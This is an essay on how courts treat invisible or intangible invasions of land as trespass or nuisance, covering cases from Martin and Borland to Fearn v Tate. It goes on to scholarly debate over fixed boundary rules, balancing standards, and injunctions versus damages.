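O'Connell then considered invasions in which no object crosses the boundary. Some courts, including his own in 1953, had treated the shock wave from blasting as a trespass when it wrecked a house, although a shock wave is only molecules pushing other molecules. O'Connell wrote that lawyers had to rethink what they meant by a thing, because in an atomic age even the uneducated had heard of the force inside the atom, and mass and energy were known to be equivalent (E = mc²). He preferred to look at an intruding object's energy or force instead of its size. He defined trespass as any intrusion that invades the possessor's protected interest in exclusive possession, whether by visible matter, invisible matter or energy that only a physicist can measure.

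The argument from size is better than the argument from energy. Fluoride particles carry almost no energy when they settle on a field. They did harm because they were poisonous, and O'Connell had to add that a chemical force is just as real even if something else has to set it off. Taken literally, an energy test would also make a neighbour's porch light a stronger case of trespass than the fluoride.

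O'Connell therefore needed a way to avoid treating the light from every lamp as a trespass, and he had to account for the drive-in case. He offered two explanations of the case. An intrusion can be too trifling for a court to notice, such as a candle shone at the screen or one grain of sand thrown over the boundary. Or it can be substantial but disturb a particular use that does not deserve protection, which is how he preferred to explain the floodlights. He thought the cinema might well have won in trespass if the track's owners had deliberately pointed their lights at the screen. Concentrated light could also be a trespass, and he quoted a 1916 Iowa opinion's example of an amateur scientist whose burning glass accidentally sets fire to something on the lot next door.

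Chief Justice McAllister agreed that the Martins should win but refused to join the attempt to reconcile the two cases. He had a point, because Brand had written that nuisance law, not trespass law, governed the floodlights, and had not suggested that the light entered the land in a way that did not count.

O'Connell accepted that under his definition trespass "involves a weighing process", though a more limited one than nuisance, because judges have to decide whether an intrusion is trifling and whether a use deserves protection. He looked for limits in the reasons for protecting owners against harmless entries. Trespass had once been a crime because it was likely to start a fight, and an owner's feeling that nobody should interfere with their property still mattered most. This explains the Jacques' anger about the mobile home quite well, but fluoride less well, because invisible particles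 offend nobody until someone finds out that they are there.

Probe International's *Trespass Case Summaries* quotes the district judge in a second Oregon fluoride case, brought by a dairy called Fairview Farms. He said that scientific methods of detection now let a court establish that tangible matter had physically entered the land, and that this made it a trespass. He did not order the plant to stop, because he thought money would fully compensate the dairy. Detection makes it possible to prove that matter crossed the boundary, but a rule that counts all detectable matter will cover more as instruments improve.

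Reynolds also complained that the trial judge had made no finding on whether its fume-collection system was the most efficient in the country. The Oregon Supreme Court replied that it made no difference in trespass whether Reynolds was reckless or blameless. Oregon has kept the *Martin* definition. In *Ream v. Keen* (1992), its judges applied it to a farmer who had burned stubble and sent smoke over the neighbours' land, where the smell lingered.

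### Trespass with proof of damage

J. H. and Sarah Borland owned about 159 acres near Troy, Alabama, where they raised cattle and grew crops and pecans. In 1968 Sanders Lead opened a plant across the road to recover lead from old car batteries, and put the smelter on the side nearest their farm. Fibre bags in a separate building were supposed to filter the smoke. Properly installed and used, such a system catches more than 99% of the lead, but the bags caught fire twice when the cooling system failed. The Borlands said lead and sulphur compounds had built up on their farm.

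The trial judge ruled against the Borlands, partly because he thought a smelter was not liable if it complied with the state's air pollution statute. He also noted that the lead plant next door had made the farm more valuable as industrial land. The Alabama Supreme Court rejected both reasons and ordered a new trial. The statute expressly preserved private claims, and if a rise in value were a defence, a company could in effect condemn its neighbour's farm for its own purposes. The court said the Borlands' damages should reflect their wish to farm the land.

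The court followed *Martin* in dropping the requirement of a visible object, but it did not adopt the rule that an owner need not prove harm. For an indirect invasion such as drifting pollution, an owner has to prove four things:

1. The invasion affected the owner's interest in exclusive possession.
2. The defendant intentionally did the act that led to it. Running the furnace is enough, and there need be no wish to pollute.
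3. The defendant could reasonably have foreseen that the act might cause such an invasion.
4. The invasion did substantial damage to the land itself.

Direct invasions stayed under the old rule, so a person who walks onto the Borlands' farm is liable even if they do no damage. Under the fourth element, owners can sue in trespass over smoke only if it deposits something, such as lead, that substantially damages the land. They can perhaps sue in nuisance as well. Owners who are merely made uncomfortable by smoke or a bad smell have a nuisance claim instead. The court realized that its ruling might seem to let owners sue any passing motorist whose exhaust settled on their land, and answered that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A year later, the Alabama Supreme Court repeated that not every indirect invasion was a trespass.

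The opinion also discusses a 1961 Oregon case in which a woman sued her son-in-law, who lived next door, for shouting obscenities and making vile gestures at her. The Oregon judges thought it reasonably obvious that the light travelling from his hands to her eyes, and the sound from his throat to her ears, did not trespass on her land. The Alabama Supreme Court agreed, but noted that this was obvious only because the light and sound were no stronger than usual and the harm came from what the words and gestures meant.

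Michael and Marie Bradley's case was a harder test of the damage requirement. In 1978 they bought land on Vashon Island, Washington, about four miles north of a copper smelter that had been running since 1902. The American Smelting and Refining Company admitted that arsenic and cadmium particles from its chimney, undetectable by human senses, had landed on their property. The smelter met the federal air-quality standards, and the record contained no proof of actual damage.

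In *Bradley v. American Smelting and Refining Co* (1985), a federal court asked the Washington Supreme Court whether the company's emissions could be a trespass. Justice Callow readily found intent. The company had known since 1905 that the wind sometimes blew its emissions over the island, and one purpose of the tall chimney was to spread them as widely as possible. In law, a person intends a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. Someone who fires into a dense crowd therefore intends to hit somebody, even if they hope to miss.

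On damage, though, the Washington judges took the same view as Alabama's. They required it to be actual and substantial, because they feared that otherwise every landowner "within a hundred miles of a manufacturing plant" could sue. The Bradleys had established that invisible particles could count as a trespass, but they lost their case. ELR's *Bradley v. American Smelting & Ref. Co* (1986) reports that the federal court found more arsenic and cadmium than soil normally contains, but no proof of a health hazard. Without actual damage there was no trespass, and the deposits were not a nuisance because nobody could perceive them, so they did not substantially interfere with the use of the land.

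It is hard to call this trespass in the sense that mattered to the Jacques, who had lost nothing but won $100,000 because the wrong was overriding their refusal. The Bradleys had no right to refuse the arsenic that a company knowingly dropped on their land. They could object only to damage, like a nuisance claimant.

The claim still differs somewhat from a nuisance claim. Washington allowed three years to sue for trespass and two for nuisance. Alabama's four elements do not include the usefulness of the smelter, so a company cannot avoid liability by pointing to the jobs it provides. They also require damage to the land, whereas nuisance can be based on the discomfort of the people who live there. The owner has a right to compensation for contamination, however valuable the polluting business is. This right is useful but much weaker than a right to exclude.

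### Noise at night in Lodi

California's judges had a simpler case in 1982, because nothing had settled on the land. A steel fabricating plant in Lodi opened in 1959 with a daytime shift. Interlake Steel bought it in 1969 and ran it around the clock, including a loud punch press. Twenty-two retirees in 14 neighbouring homes could not sleep. In 1974 they sued in nuisance for an order limiting the hours and the noise. They lost because a state statute protects businesses in properly zoned areas from such orders unless they use unnecessary and injurious methods. While that suit was pending, they had filed a second one for trespass, seeking money.

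In *Wilson v. Interlake Steel Co* (1982), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that noise alone cannot be a trespass. Both sides agreed that the noise had substantially disrupted the residents' lives, but that it had damaged no building and no particles had crossed the boundary. The court adopted the torts scholar William Prosser's distinction between felling a tree across a neighbour's boundary, which is a trespass, and keeping the neighbour awake by running a rolling mill, which is a nuisance. Vibration that cracks a wall can still be a trespass in California, as can a deposit of particles. The court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the residents could recover damages in nuisance, because courts had read the zoning statute as barring injunctions but not claims for damages.

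A fall in the value of a house does not count as physical damage for this purpose. *Trespass and Nuisance* describes a 1996 case in which a family complained that a utility had added power lines next to their new home and dramatically raised the level of radiation. The California court classed electric and magnetic fields with noise, and the family's trespass claim failed because they had alleged only a loss in property value. People living beside a humming data centre in California would face the same rule and would have to sue in nuisance. If the zoning permits the building, they could probably get damages more easily than an order to stop the noise.

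### Michigan's and Minnesota's refusals

In the late 1990s the Empire Mine in northern Michigan was producing eight million tons of iron ore a year. When its neighbours in the village of Palmer sued, it was blasting about three times a week. They complained of cracked masonry, broken sewer pipes, sleepless nights and a fine, oily dust that turned the snow grey or black. The mine had stayed within air-quality standards. A month's dust in Palmer was thinner than a sheet of paper, but four times what settled on the surrounding communities.

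In *Adams v. Cleveland-Cliffs Iron Co*, a Michigan trial judge told the jury that dust, noise or vibration could be a trespass if it affected a neighbour's property. The jurors awarded 52 plaintiffs a total of $599,199 for trespass but could not agree on nuisance. The Michigan Court of Appeals set the verdict aside in 1999 and sent the case back. It held that trespass in Michigan requires a direct intrusion by a physical, tangible object, so noise and vibration can never qualify, even if they shatter every window and bring down every wall.

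The Michigan Court of Appeals thought that *Martin*, *Borland* and *Bradley* had weakened trespass while trying to extend it. It reasoned that a court that counts particles as an entry must require substantial damage to limit claims, and will then have to weigh that damage against the value of the defendant's work. Owners would end up having to justify their wish to exclude people. Alabama and Washington did both require substantial damage, but the weighing does not necessarily follow. Alabama's four elements, for example, require damage without considering the smelter's value to society. Washington came closer to Michigan's prediction, because its judges suggested that a court might refuse an injunction against a company that had done everything technically possible to control its emissions.

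Michigan's version also depends less on physics than the word "tangible" suggests. The judges conceded that one can touch dust, but excluded it because it does not "normally occupy the land on which it settles" in any meaningful way and simply becomes part of the surroundings. They also loosened the requirement of directness to cover any means that the defendant knew or should have known would bring something onto the land. The wind's role in carrying the dust was therefore no longer much of an obstacle for the people of Palmer, who lost their verdict because the judges did not count dust as tangible.

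Minnesota reached the same result for pesticide. On 15 June 2007, a farmers' cooperative sprayed weedkillers on a field next to Oluf and Debra Johnson's organic farm while the wind was blowing towards the farm at 9 to 21 miles an hour. State inspectors found traces of one weedkiller, dicamba, and visible damage to the soybeans, and the Johnsons destroyed about ten acres. After two more incidents in 2008, tests found small amounts of pesticide in their alfalfa. The Johnsons kept the affected fields out of organic production for another three years because they believed that any amount of pesticide disqualified them.

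A state appeals court let them sue in trespass, but the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Johnson v. Paynesville Farmers Union Cooperative Oil Company* (2012). Chief Justice Gildea reasoned that a person or a solid object on the land forces the owner to share possession of it, but drifting particles do not. She argued that if particles could be a trespass without causing damage, countless people would be liable, because the air always contains particles from many sources. Requiring damage would contradict Minnesota's precedents, which let an owner sue over even a trivial trespass. She also saw no practical reason to extend trespass to particles, since Minnesota sets the same six-year limit for trespass and nuisance claims, and a two-year limit for pesticide claims whatever the owner calls them.

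Justice Page dissented, and would have found a trespass where an airborne substance settles on land and damages it. Gildea replied that courts would then have to decide how much damage by what kind of substance was enough, and that such fine distinctions would cause confusion. But her own rule also needs fine distinctions. Earlier Minnesota cases had treated the entry of shotgun pellets and floodwater as trespass, while her definition of particulate matter includes liquid droplets, so courts would have to decide where between a droplet and a flood water becomes tangible.

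The majority said that nuisance and negligence were adequate, but it also narrowed the Johnsons' claims under both. It held that the federal organic rules restrict pesticides that a farmer applies on purpose and do not cover drift, so the Johnsons could not use those rules to claim three years of lost organic prices. Their other nuisance and negligence claims went back to the trial court.

In the table, "harm" means what the owner has to prove beyond the fact that something crossed.

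| What crossed | Where and when | Label | Harm the owner must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray floodlight | Oregon, 1948 | Nuisance | Substantial and unreasonable interference with a use that is not abnormally sensitive |
| Fluoride particles | Oregon, 1959 | Trespass | None in principle, if the intrusion is more than trifling |
| Lead particles | Alabama, 1979 | Trespass, possibly nuisance too | Substantial damage to the land |
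| Noise alone | California, 1982 | Nuisance | Interference with use and enjoyment |
| Arsenic and cadmium particles | Washington, 1985 | Trespass | Actual and substantial damage |
| Dust, noise and vibration | Michigan, 1999 | Nuisance | Significant harm from unreasonable interference |
| Pesticide drift | Minnesota, 2012 | Nuisance or negligence | Interference with use, or damage from carelessness |

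The American Law Institute's new fourth Restatement of Property is closer to Michigan's rule than to Oregon's. The second Restatement of Torts, which the Washington judges quoted in *Bradley*, makes a person liable for intentionally causing "a thing" to enter land. The new Restatement requires "a tangible thing", which excludes noise and light. Its draft definition of nuisance covers interference that is not a trespass, so under that wording one invasion cannot be both, although in Alabama it can. The word "tangible" does not by itself settle whether dust counts, because Michigan judges have called dust intangible while admitting that people can touch it. Courts in Oregon and Alabama remain free to keep their own definitions.

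### Looking into the flats beside Tate Modern

Looking into a room is even harder to describe as an entry, because the light that lets a person see in travels out of the room. No test of directness, size or energy would cover it. But people who are constantly watched lose much of the use of their homes, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether that could be a nuisance.

In 2016 the Tate Modern art gallery in London opened a ten-storey extension with a public viewing platform on the top floor. Flats with walls made mainly of glass stood opposite, at about the same height. *Fearn & Ors v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (Wiss-Carline, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of visitors a year could see into the living areas. Some took photographs. The residents asked for an order requiring the gallery to prevent this, or for damages.

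According to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court allows appeal by residents*, the High Court and the Court of Appeal both rejected the claim, but for different reasons. The trial judge thought the residents had made themselves unusually exposed by buying flats with glass walls, and could reasonably draw blinds or hang curtains. The Court of Appeal held that overlooking a neighbour's home could not be a nuisance.

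The Supreme Court ruled for the residents by three votes to two. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, saw no limit in principle to what can be a nuisance. He compared living in the flats to "being on display in a zoo", as 5RB's *Supreme Court win for flat owners in Fearn v Tate* (2023) reports. Exchange Chambers' *Living in a zoo* stresses that overlooking alone was not enough. The gallery was liable because it invited crowds to a platform to look out, which is not a common or ordinary use of land in that part of London or anywhere else.

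The gallery's side could point to a case in which the High Court of Australia found no nuisance when a man broadcast commentary on races he watched from outside the track. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), the majority answered that the case was about broadcasting and lost profits, and that the Australian court had not decided that overlooking was always lawful. The majority found a closer match in another case, where a neighbour's surveillance camera and its motion-activated light were a nuisance. Leggatt also answered the argument that city dwellers have to put up with being seen. He said that neighbours have to put up with ordinary household noise too, but that this does not entitle anyone to have a brass band practise next door all day.

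Lord Sales dissented, and Lord Kitchin agreed with him. Lord Sales accepted that visual intrusion could in principle be a nuisance, but thought the test should be whether each side was behaving reasonably towards the other. Under that test, a court would consider the character of the neighbourhood and whether people in glass-walled flats can fairly be expected to take ordinary steps to screen themselves.

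The judges disagreed mainly about who should have to adapt. The trial judge in London was wrong to treat the flats' glass walls much like the screen of the Oregon drive-in cinema, which lost because it needed more darkness than other uses of land. Light as bright as a full moon would not have troubled an ordinary household, but a crowd looking into its home would. The majority's reliance on common and ordinary use is also a problem, because the first person to use land in a new way is always doing something uncommon, however considerate they are. That hardly mattered here, since the gallery could have closed or screened the side of the platform that faced the flats. The UK Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court to decide between an injunction and damages.

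## Why does the law use a fixed line for some crossings and a weighing of interests for others?

Lord Sales would have decided the Tate case by asking whether the gallery and its neighbours were treating each other reasonably. Many American courts decide nuisance cases in a similar way, but use a list of factors from the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts. Trespass has no such list. Merrill (1985) points out in *Trespass, Nuisance, and the Costs of Determining Property Rights* that the right to exclude is therefore much stronger against a truck, for example, than against a smell.

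### The balancing test

Under section 822 of the second Restatement, a defendant is liable for an interference that is both intentional and unreasonable. Accidental interference creates liability only if it results from carelessness, recklessness or an abnormally dangerous activity. Intent is rarely hard to prove, because a factory owner usually knows about the interference after the first few complaints.

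Most of the argument is about the word "unreasonable", and section 826 gives two alternative tests for it. Under section 826(a), the gravity of the harm must outweigh the utility of the defendant's conduct. Under section 826(b), the harm must be serious, and the defendant must be able to pay for it, and for similar harm to others, without having to stop the conduct.

Section 827 lists what bears on the gravity of the harm:

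- its extent, including how long it lasts;
- its character, since a cracked wall usually counts for more than annoyance;
- the social value of the use it disturbs;
- how well that use suits the locality;
- how hard it would be for the person harmed to avoid it, for example by closing a window.

Section 828 lists the factors that bear on the utility of the conduct: the social value of its main purpose, how well it suits the locality, and how impractical it would be to prevent the interference. Locality therefore counts on both sides of the weighing. If someone builds a house among foundries, the location weakens the householder's complaint and strengthens the foundries' defence.

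An abnormally sensitive claimant, such as the drive-in cinema in Oregon, usually loses before the court weighs the parties' interests. The judges in that case therefore did not have to compare the value of showing films with the value of horse racing.

The factors have no set weights, and there is no common unit for comparing a family's sleep with a factory's payroll, so a lot depends on the judge or jury. LexPlug's *Carpenter v. The Double R Cattle Company, Inc* reports that Idaho homeowners sued over a cattle feedlot that had expanded in 1977 to hold about 9,000 animals. They lost at trial, and an appeals court thought the jury should have heard about section 826(b), but in 1985 the Idaho Supreme Court disagreed and restored the original judgment. According to PastPaperHero's *Carpenter v. Double R Cattle Co*, the court approved of letting jurors consider the community's interest, ordinary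 business practice and how each side came to be where it was, along with harm and utility. In Idaho, a business can therefore do serious harm to its neighbours and owe them nothing if it is valuable enough.

That seems unfair to the neighbours. *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* argues that some harm is an unavoidable side effect of work society wants to keep, but that those who cause the harm and profit from it should bear its cost. The feedlot's value is a good reason to let it stay open, but it is much less clear why the neighbours should subsidize it. Section 826(b) addresses this problem but oddly exempts a business too marginal to pay its neighbours, who must then rely on the weighing in section 826(a).

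States have chosen different parts of the test. New Mexico's Court of Appeals accepts both parts, in an opinion published by NMOneSource. It also held that a plant's owners could not escape liability by showing that they had tried to reduce the plant's effects and had complied with the regulators' requests. West Virginia adopted a version of section 826(a) in *Hendricks v. Stalnaker* (1989). *The Silent Revolution in West Virginia's Law of Nuisance* (Lewin, 1990) quotes that version as comparing the gravity of the harm with "the social value of the activity alleged to cause the harm".

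### Courts that leave usefulness out

Some courts decide liability without considering how useful the defendant's activity is to the public. In *Jost v. Dairyland Power Cooperative* (1969), sulphur fumes from a power station had damaged nearby farms, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the public's need for electricity was no defence. The majority of the UK Supreme Court likewise held that the Tate's public benefit was no defence.

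The trial judge's suggestion that the residents could lower their blinds got a "particularly frosty reception" from the majority, according to Oxford Law Blogs. An American court applying section 827 would have considered how much of a burden it was to lower them, though it might still have ruled for the residents. The same commentary concludes that all nuisance liability in England is now a question of threshold. Judges still have to decide when an interference is substantial and what counts as an ordinary use of land, but they no longer have to decide whether a gallery is worth more than the privacy of the people opposite.

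In 1942 Prosser called nuisance the law's "garbage can" because lawyers used the word for the cause of a harm, the harm itself and the resulting liability. The Texas Supreme Court has since tried to make the subject clearer by holding that the word refers only to a type of legal injury, not to the defendant's conduct.

### Merrill's explanation: the cost of bargaining

Merrill explains the difference between trespass and nuisance by how easily people can bargain. When bargaining is easy, he argues, the legal system tends towards rules that make it easy to work out who has the right, such as the strict rule of trespass. It tends towards methods that take more work, such as the weighing of interests in nuisance, when bargaining is hard.

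Steenberg Homes knew whose field it wanted to cross and had only one couple to ask, so it needed only a clear rule about who could refuse. If crossing had been worth more to the company than refusing was to the couple, they could have agreed on a price. A smelter's owner, by contrast, would have to find and pay everyone downwind, and any of them could hold out for more. The parties are unlikely to correct a judge's mistake in such a case by bargaining, so it makes sense to put more effort into avoiding one.

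Suppose a bright-line rule costs 1 unit to apply in each dispute and awards the right to the side that values it less in 10% of cases. A reasonableness standard costs 8 units and makes that error in 2% of cases. If each error causes a loss of *L*, the average cost of a dispute is 1 + 0.10*L* under the rule and 8 + 0.02*L* under the standard.

| Invented case | Cost under the rule | Cost under the standard |
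|---|---|---|
| Each error loses 50, and nobody can bargain | 6 | 9 |
| Each error loses 500, and nobody can bargain | 51 | 18 |
| The parties can trade away any error for 2 | 1.2 | 8.04 |

The bottom row supports Merrill. When correcting an error by agreement costs only 2, the rule is far cheaper however much is at stake. But the top row shows that a standard is justified only if errors cause large losses and bargaining is expensive. In this example the two methods cost the same when an error causes a loss of 87.5. Below that, the rule is cheaper even if the parties can never bargain.

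This suggests amending Merrill's claim slightly, to say that weighing interests is worth the effort only when bargaining is hard and mistakes have serious consequences. Nuisance law already works roughly like this. A claim over a trivial interference fails because the harm is not substantial, so the judge does not have to weigh anything and in effect applies a simple rule in favour of the person causing it.

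Some disputes fit Merrill's account less well. A couple kept awake by one neighbour's weekly parties have only one person to bargain with, but judges still treat the noise as a possible nuisance. Perhaps this is because noise often reaches many people and courts need one approach for noise in general. An airline could hardly bargain with every landowner on its route, which on Merrill's account should favour weighing. Instead, legislatures adopted minimum altitudes and let pilots fly above them without landowners' permission. When nearly everyone agrees who should have a right, lawmakers can assign it with a rule that is easy to apply.

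The Jacques are also an awkward case. Bargaining with them was easy, but it failed because they did not want money. An economist could say that their refusal proved they valued the right more than Steenberg did, so the rule produced no error, or that a deal was prohibitively hard to reach. With both explanations available, it is hard to think of a refusal that would count against the theory.

Merrill also argues that mechanical rules that are cheap to apply make trade easier, a benefit that people miss if they think of rules only as a way to decide lawsuits. People don't want to pay for permission before they know whether they need it, and that is harder to know under a standard. The example therefore probably makes the standard look better than it is, since it assumes that bargaining costs 2 under either method.

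### What people need to know, and how often

Henry Smith, another property scholar, emphasizes information more than bargaining. *Exclusion versus Governance* (Smith 2002) describes two strategies for defining property rights, at opposite ends of a spectrum. Exclusion uses a rough proxy, such as the edge of a field, and lets the owner choose among the uses inside it. Governance singles out particular activities, as a court does when it limits the hours of a punch press.

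With a fixed boundary, people need to know very little. A stranger who comes to a field needs to know only that it belongs to someone else, not whether the owner is growing wheat, resting the soil or keeping the snow untouched for no reason. *Patent Infringement as Nuisance* (Newman, 2009) explains that under governance, where the law weighs interests, owners, neighbours and officials all have to make fine distinctions between uses.

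Smith (2004), in *Exclusion and Property Rules in the Law of Nuisance*, argues that even nuisance relies on the boundary more than its balancing factors suggest. Courts still concentrate on who sent what onto whose land, although scholars have repeatedly called for more balancing. *Hendricks* is a good test of this because West Virginia's judges said they were balancing. One family's water well prevented their neighbours from installing a septic system, since health rules required a distance between the two. Neither use was more unusual than the other. The judges thought the interests were about equal, or slightly in favour of the well, partly because a septic system is more likely to drain onto the land next door, so they relied on the direction of the invasion even while balancing.

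Smith's account explains the Tate and the derelict building in Manhattan less well, because in both cases nothing crossed onto the claimant's land. He allows for some governance at the edges of nuisance, so these cases do not refute him, but they show that a nuisance does not require a boundary crossing. Open Casebook says a nuisance ruling can look like a decision about whether someone has crossed a boundary, or like regulation by a judge who decides whose interests should prevail. The Tate ruling is easier to understand as regulation.

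Newman adds a practical reason for this difference. Builders can usually find out before they start whether they will need someone else's land, but a factory owner can rarely predict exactly how far a smell will travel, how bad it will be or what it will cost the neighbours, and may have to open the factory to find out. It seems fair to hold people strictly to a line they could have checked with a survey, and to be more flexible about effects they could not have measured in advance.

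These scholars now have some influence over the law they have been explaining. Smith is the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Fourth, Property*, and Merrill and Newman are among the Associate Reporters. The Institute says on its page for the project that lawyers and judges may cite approved drafts as its current position until the official text appears. If courts adopt the draft and rely more on boundaries, that will not be independent evidence that Smith was right about how they decided cases before.

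Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, points out that rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to decide their content in advance. Standards take more work afterwards, both for people deciding how to behave and for courts judging what they did. A rule therefore makes more sense when the same situation comes up often. This helps explain why some fixed lines are worth drawing at all, which bargaining and information do not.

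In the invented example, the rule saves 3 per dispute when an error loses 50, so if it costs 600 to research and draft, it recovers that cost after 200 disputes. Disputes over public viewing platforms opposite glass-walled flats are too rare to justify writing a rule. Drone deliveries are a better candidate because operators may soon be making thousands of nearly identical flights a day, which is a good argument for the 200-foot line that the Uniform Law Commission dropped.

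Kaplow separates the choice between a fixed line and a weighing of interests from the question of how complicated a law should be. A regulator can fix even complicated minimum flight altitudes in advance, such as ones that vary with the aircraft, the terrain and the time of day, whereas a pilot may not know what a simple phrase like "reasonable height" means until a court has ruled. Kaplow also notes that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out how it applies to them.

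### Rights before costs

Some scholars think it is a mistake to begin with costs. Richard Epstein, a law professor, begins with corrective justice, the idea that someone who wrongs another person must put it right. *Nuisance Law* (Epstein, 1979) treats an invasion of a neighbour's land as wrong on its face, even if the activity behind it is useful. Usefulness only limits this rule. Owners have to put up with minor interference when lawsuits and bargaining would both be expensive, each right is worth little, and everyone who loses a right gains a similar freedom in return.

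Epstein's favourite source for this limit is Baron Bramwell's opinion in *Bamford v. Turnley* (1862), an English case about brick-burning. In a lecture published by the Federalist Society, Epstein quotes Bramwell's "rule of give and take, live and let live". Ordinary households all make some noise and smoke, and each is compensated in kind because it gains more from this freedom than it loses by putting up with the others. Without the rule, people could demand payment or an injunction over trifles, and they would need thousands of agreements to reach the same result. The rule also covers the household lamp, since the people in the house opposite have lamps of their own.

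Bramwell did not extend this to harm that runs in only one direction. He said a railway benefits the public only if its gains are large enough to compensate the people whose land it takes, and so it should compensate them. By the same reasoning, the feedlot in the Idaho case should have paid the homeowners, however useful it was, because they were not keeping 9,000 cattle of their own. Epstein accepts some of Merrill's points about transaction costs, but he would not excuse a defendant from paying just because the activity was worthwhile.

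Claeys (2008), in *Jefferson Meets Coase*, attacks economic accounts more broadly. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that conflicts over land are reciprocal. In one of his examples, *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor's new consulting room, but stopping the noise would hurt the confectioner. Coase thought the judges in such cases often relied on distinctions "about as relevant as the colour of the judge's eyes". Later economists looked for the result that left the two sides best off in total, after subtracting the costs of accidents, precautions and bargaining.

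Claeys objects that this approach cannot explain why someone who enters land and damages nothing has still done wrong, which is the most basic feature of trespass. If only the total matters, a harmless entry leaves nothing to correct. He prefers the theory of natural rights that influenced American law from the founding until about 1920, in which the law's main purpose is to secure rights that people already have. He also thinks corrective justice is incomplete without such a theory, because it requires people to repair wrongs without identifying them. In a later essay, Claeys describes property as an exclusive right to decide how a thing is used, and criticizes Merrill and Smith for reducing it to a right to exclude. His version explains nuisance better, since neighbours who cannot sleep have lost much of the use of their home even though nobody has entered it.

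The objection about harmless entry is strong against economists who would add up costs in every case. It is weaker against Merrill and Smith, who can explain that courts punish harmless entries because a line is easy to apply only if judges do not reopen it each time. Claeys says he is not criticising some other schools of economics, including the new institutional economics, which studies how rules and transaction costs shape behaviour. Smith thinks his theory brings the two sides closer together.

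Scholars still disagree about what judges are doing. In *Jacque*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote about the owners' right to refuse, and the opinion does not read as an argument about saving on information. Economists usually answer that they are explaining the pattern of decisions, not the judges' words. But the pattern is mixed where the theories disagree most. An Idaho court let the usefulness of a feedlot count against its neighbours' claim, while a Wisconsin court refused to do the same for a power station.

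Claeys also fairly points out that economic accounts depend on hunches when applied to real cases. The invented example has this weakness because it requires an error rate for each method and a loss for each error, and courts have no way to measure them.

### How each form goes wrong

A fixed line forbids some crossings that do no harm, as the Jacques' case shows, and permits some harmful acts committed from outside it. If only entry mattered, landowners could dig right up to the boundary and let the neighbour's soil collapse into the hole. Nineteenth-century English judges prevented this by requiring each owner to leave enough support for the neighbouring land in its natural state. Epstein gives eavesdropping as another example. If listeners could do anything short of trespassing, people would have to put up barriers or hold private conversations in the middle of their land.

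People can also adjust their behaviour to the line. Under a 200-foot rule, a drone operator with a good camera could hover at 201 feet and still film the householder below. A judge applying a reasonableness standard could consider the operator's purpose, but neither the operator nor the householder would know the answer until the judge ruled. The Tate's neighbours had to go through three courts to get an answer, and the jurors in the Michigan mining case could not agree on nuisance.

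Experiments give only weak support for the idea that judges are more predictable under rules than under standards. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes and realistic materials to decide a case about a car accident. Some judges had to apply a rule and others a standard. The researchers also varied which way the law pointed and which side was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did, and no evidence that sympathy mattered.

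In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) describe judges who had to choose which state's law governed an accident. Under the rule, it was the law of the place where the accident happened, and under the standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Decisions were less predictable than Spamann and Klerman had expected, even under the seemingly clear rule.

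An earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), was more troubling. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the judges upheld the two defendants' convictions at rates that differed by 45 percent. Their written reasons discussed the precedent but not the defendant's characteristics. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

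Neither experiment involved nuisance or juries, and 61 judges are too few to rule out a moderate difference between rules and standards. The results also concern only disputes that reach a judge. Much of the value of a property line comes from people who see it and stay on their own side, and no courtroom experiment can measure that. Still, in the car accident study, judges who were supposed to apply the open-ended standard tended to choose the law of the place where the accident happened, as the old rule required. If judges do the same in nuisance cases, that would help explain why Smith finds so much attention to boundaries in a body of law that is supposed to balance interests.

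## Should the owner be able to stop a crossing, or only be paid for it?

When the UK Supreme Court ruled for the residents opposite Tate Modern, it left the remedy undecided. An injunction would let the residents stop visitors from looking into their flats, or set their own price for allowing it. Damages would let the gallery keep the whole viewing platform open if it paid what a judge thought the residents' loss was worth.

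An injunction gives the owner what scholars call a property rule, under which nobody may take or cross the land without the owner's consent. If the owner can only get damages, the protection is a liability rule, and others may cross if they pay a price set by a court. A heavy enough penalty can also work as a property rule. After the Jacques won $100,000 from Steenberg Homes, no sensible company would haul a mobile home across a field when it could use the road.

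### What happens if people can bargain

The modern debate grew out of Coase's 1960 article, *The Problem of Social Cost*. Coase treated harm as reciprocal. In the dispute between a confectioner and a doctor, for example, protecting the doctor would harm the confectioner. He also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the more valuable use would prevail whichever side held the right.

Farnsworth, in *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, gives the example of an upstream polluter who does $50,000 of damage to someone downstream. If the polluter has to pay for the damage, polluting costs $50,000. If the polluter has the right to pollute, the victim will offer up to $50,000 for it to stop, and a polluter who refuses gives up that money. Either way, polluting makes sense only if it is worth more than $50,000. The law still matters a great deal to both of them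 because it decides who pays whom.

Other economists named this result the Coase theorem. It assumes that both sides can afford to pay and that reaching a deal takes no time or trouble. Merrill and Smith (2011), in *Making Coasean Property More Coasean*, treat it as a thought experiment whose main lesson is about a world where deals are hard to make. In that world, a right may stay with someone who values it less than the other side does.

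They also object to Coase's view of ownership. Coase wrote that a landowner really has "the right to carry out a circumscribed list of actions". On that view, a right to emit smoke and a right to be free of it could each be on the list, and neither has priority at the outset. If ownership is instead a right to keep everyone else out, the smoke is entering something that already belongs to somebody.

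### Four ways to protect a right

In 1972 Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed published an article that organized the subject for the next generation of scholars. Sherwin explains in *The Truth About Property Rules* that they separated the question of who has a right from the question of how the law protects it. They preferred property rules when bargaining was easy, because a price that both sides accept is more reliable than an official one. When bargaining was difficult, they preferred liability rules, because a worthwhile exchange might otherwise never happen.

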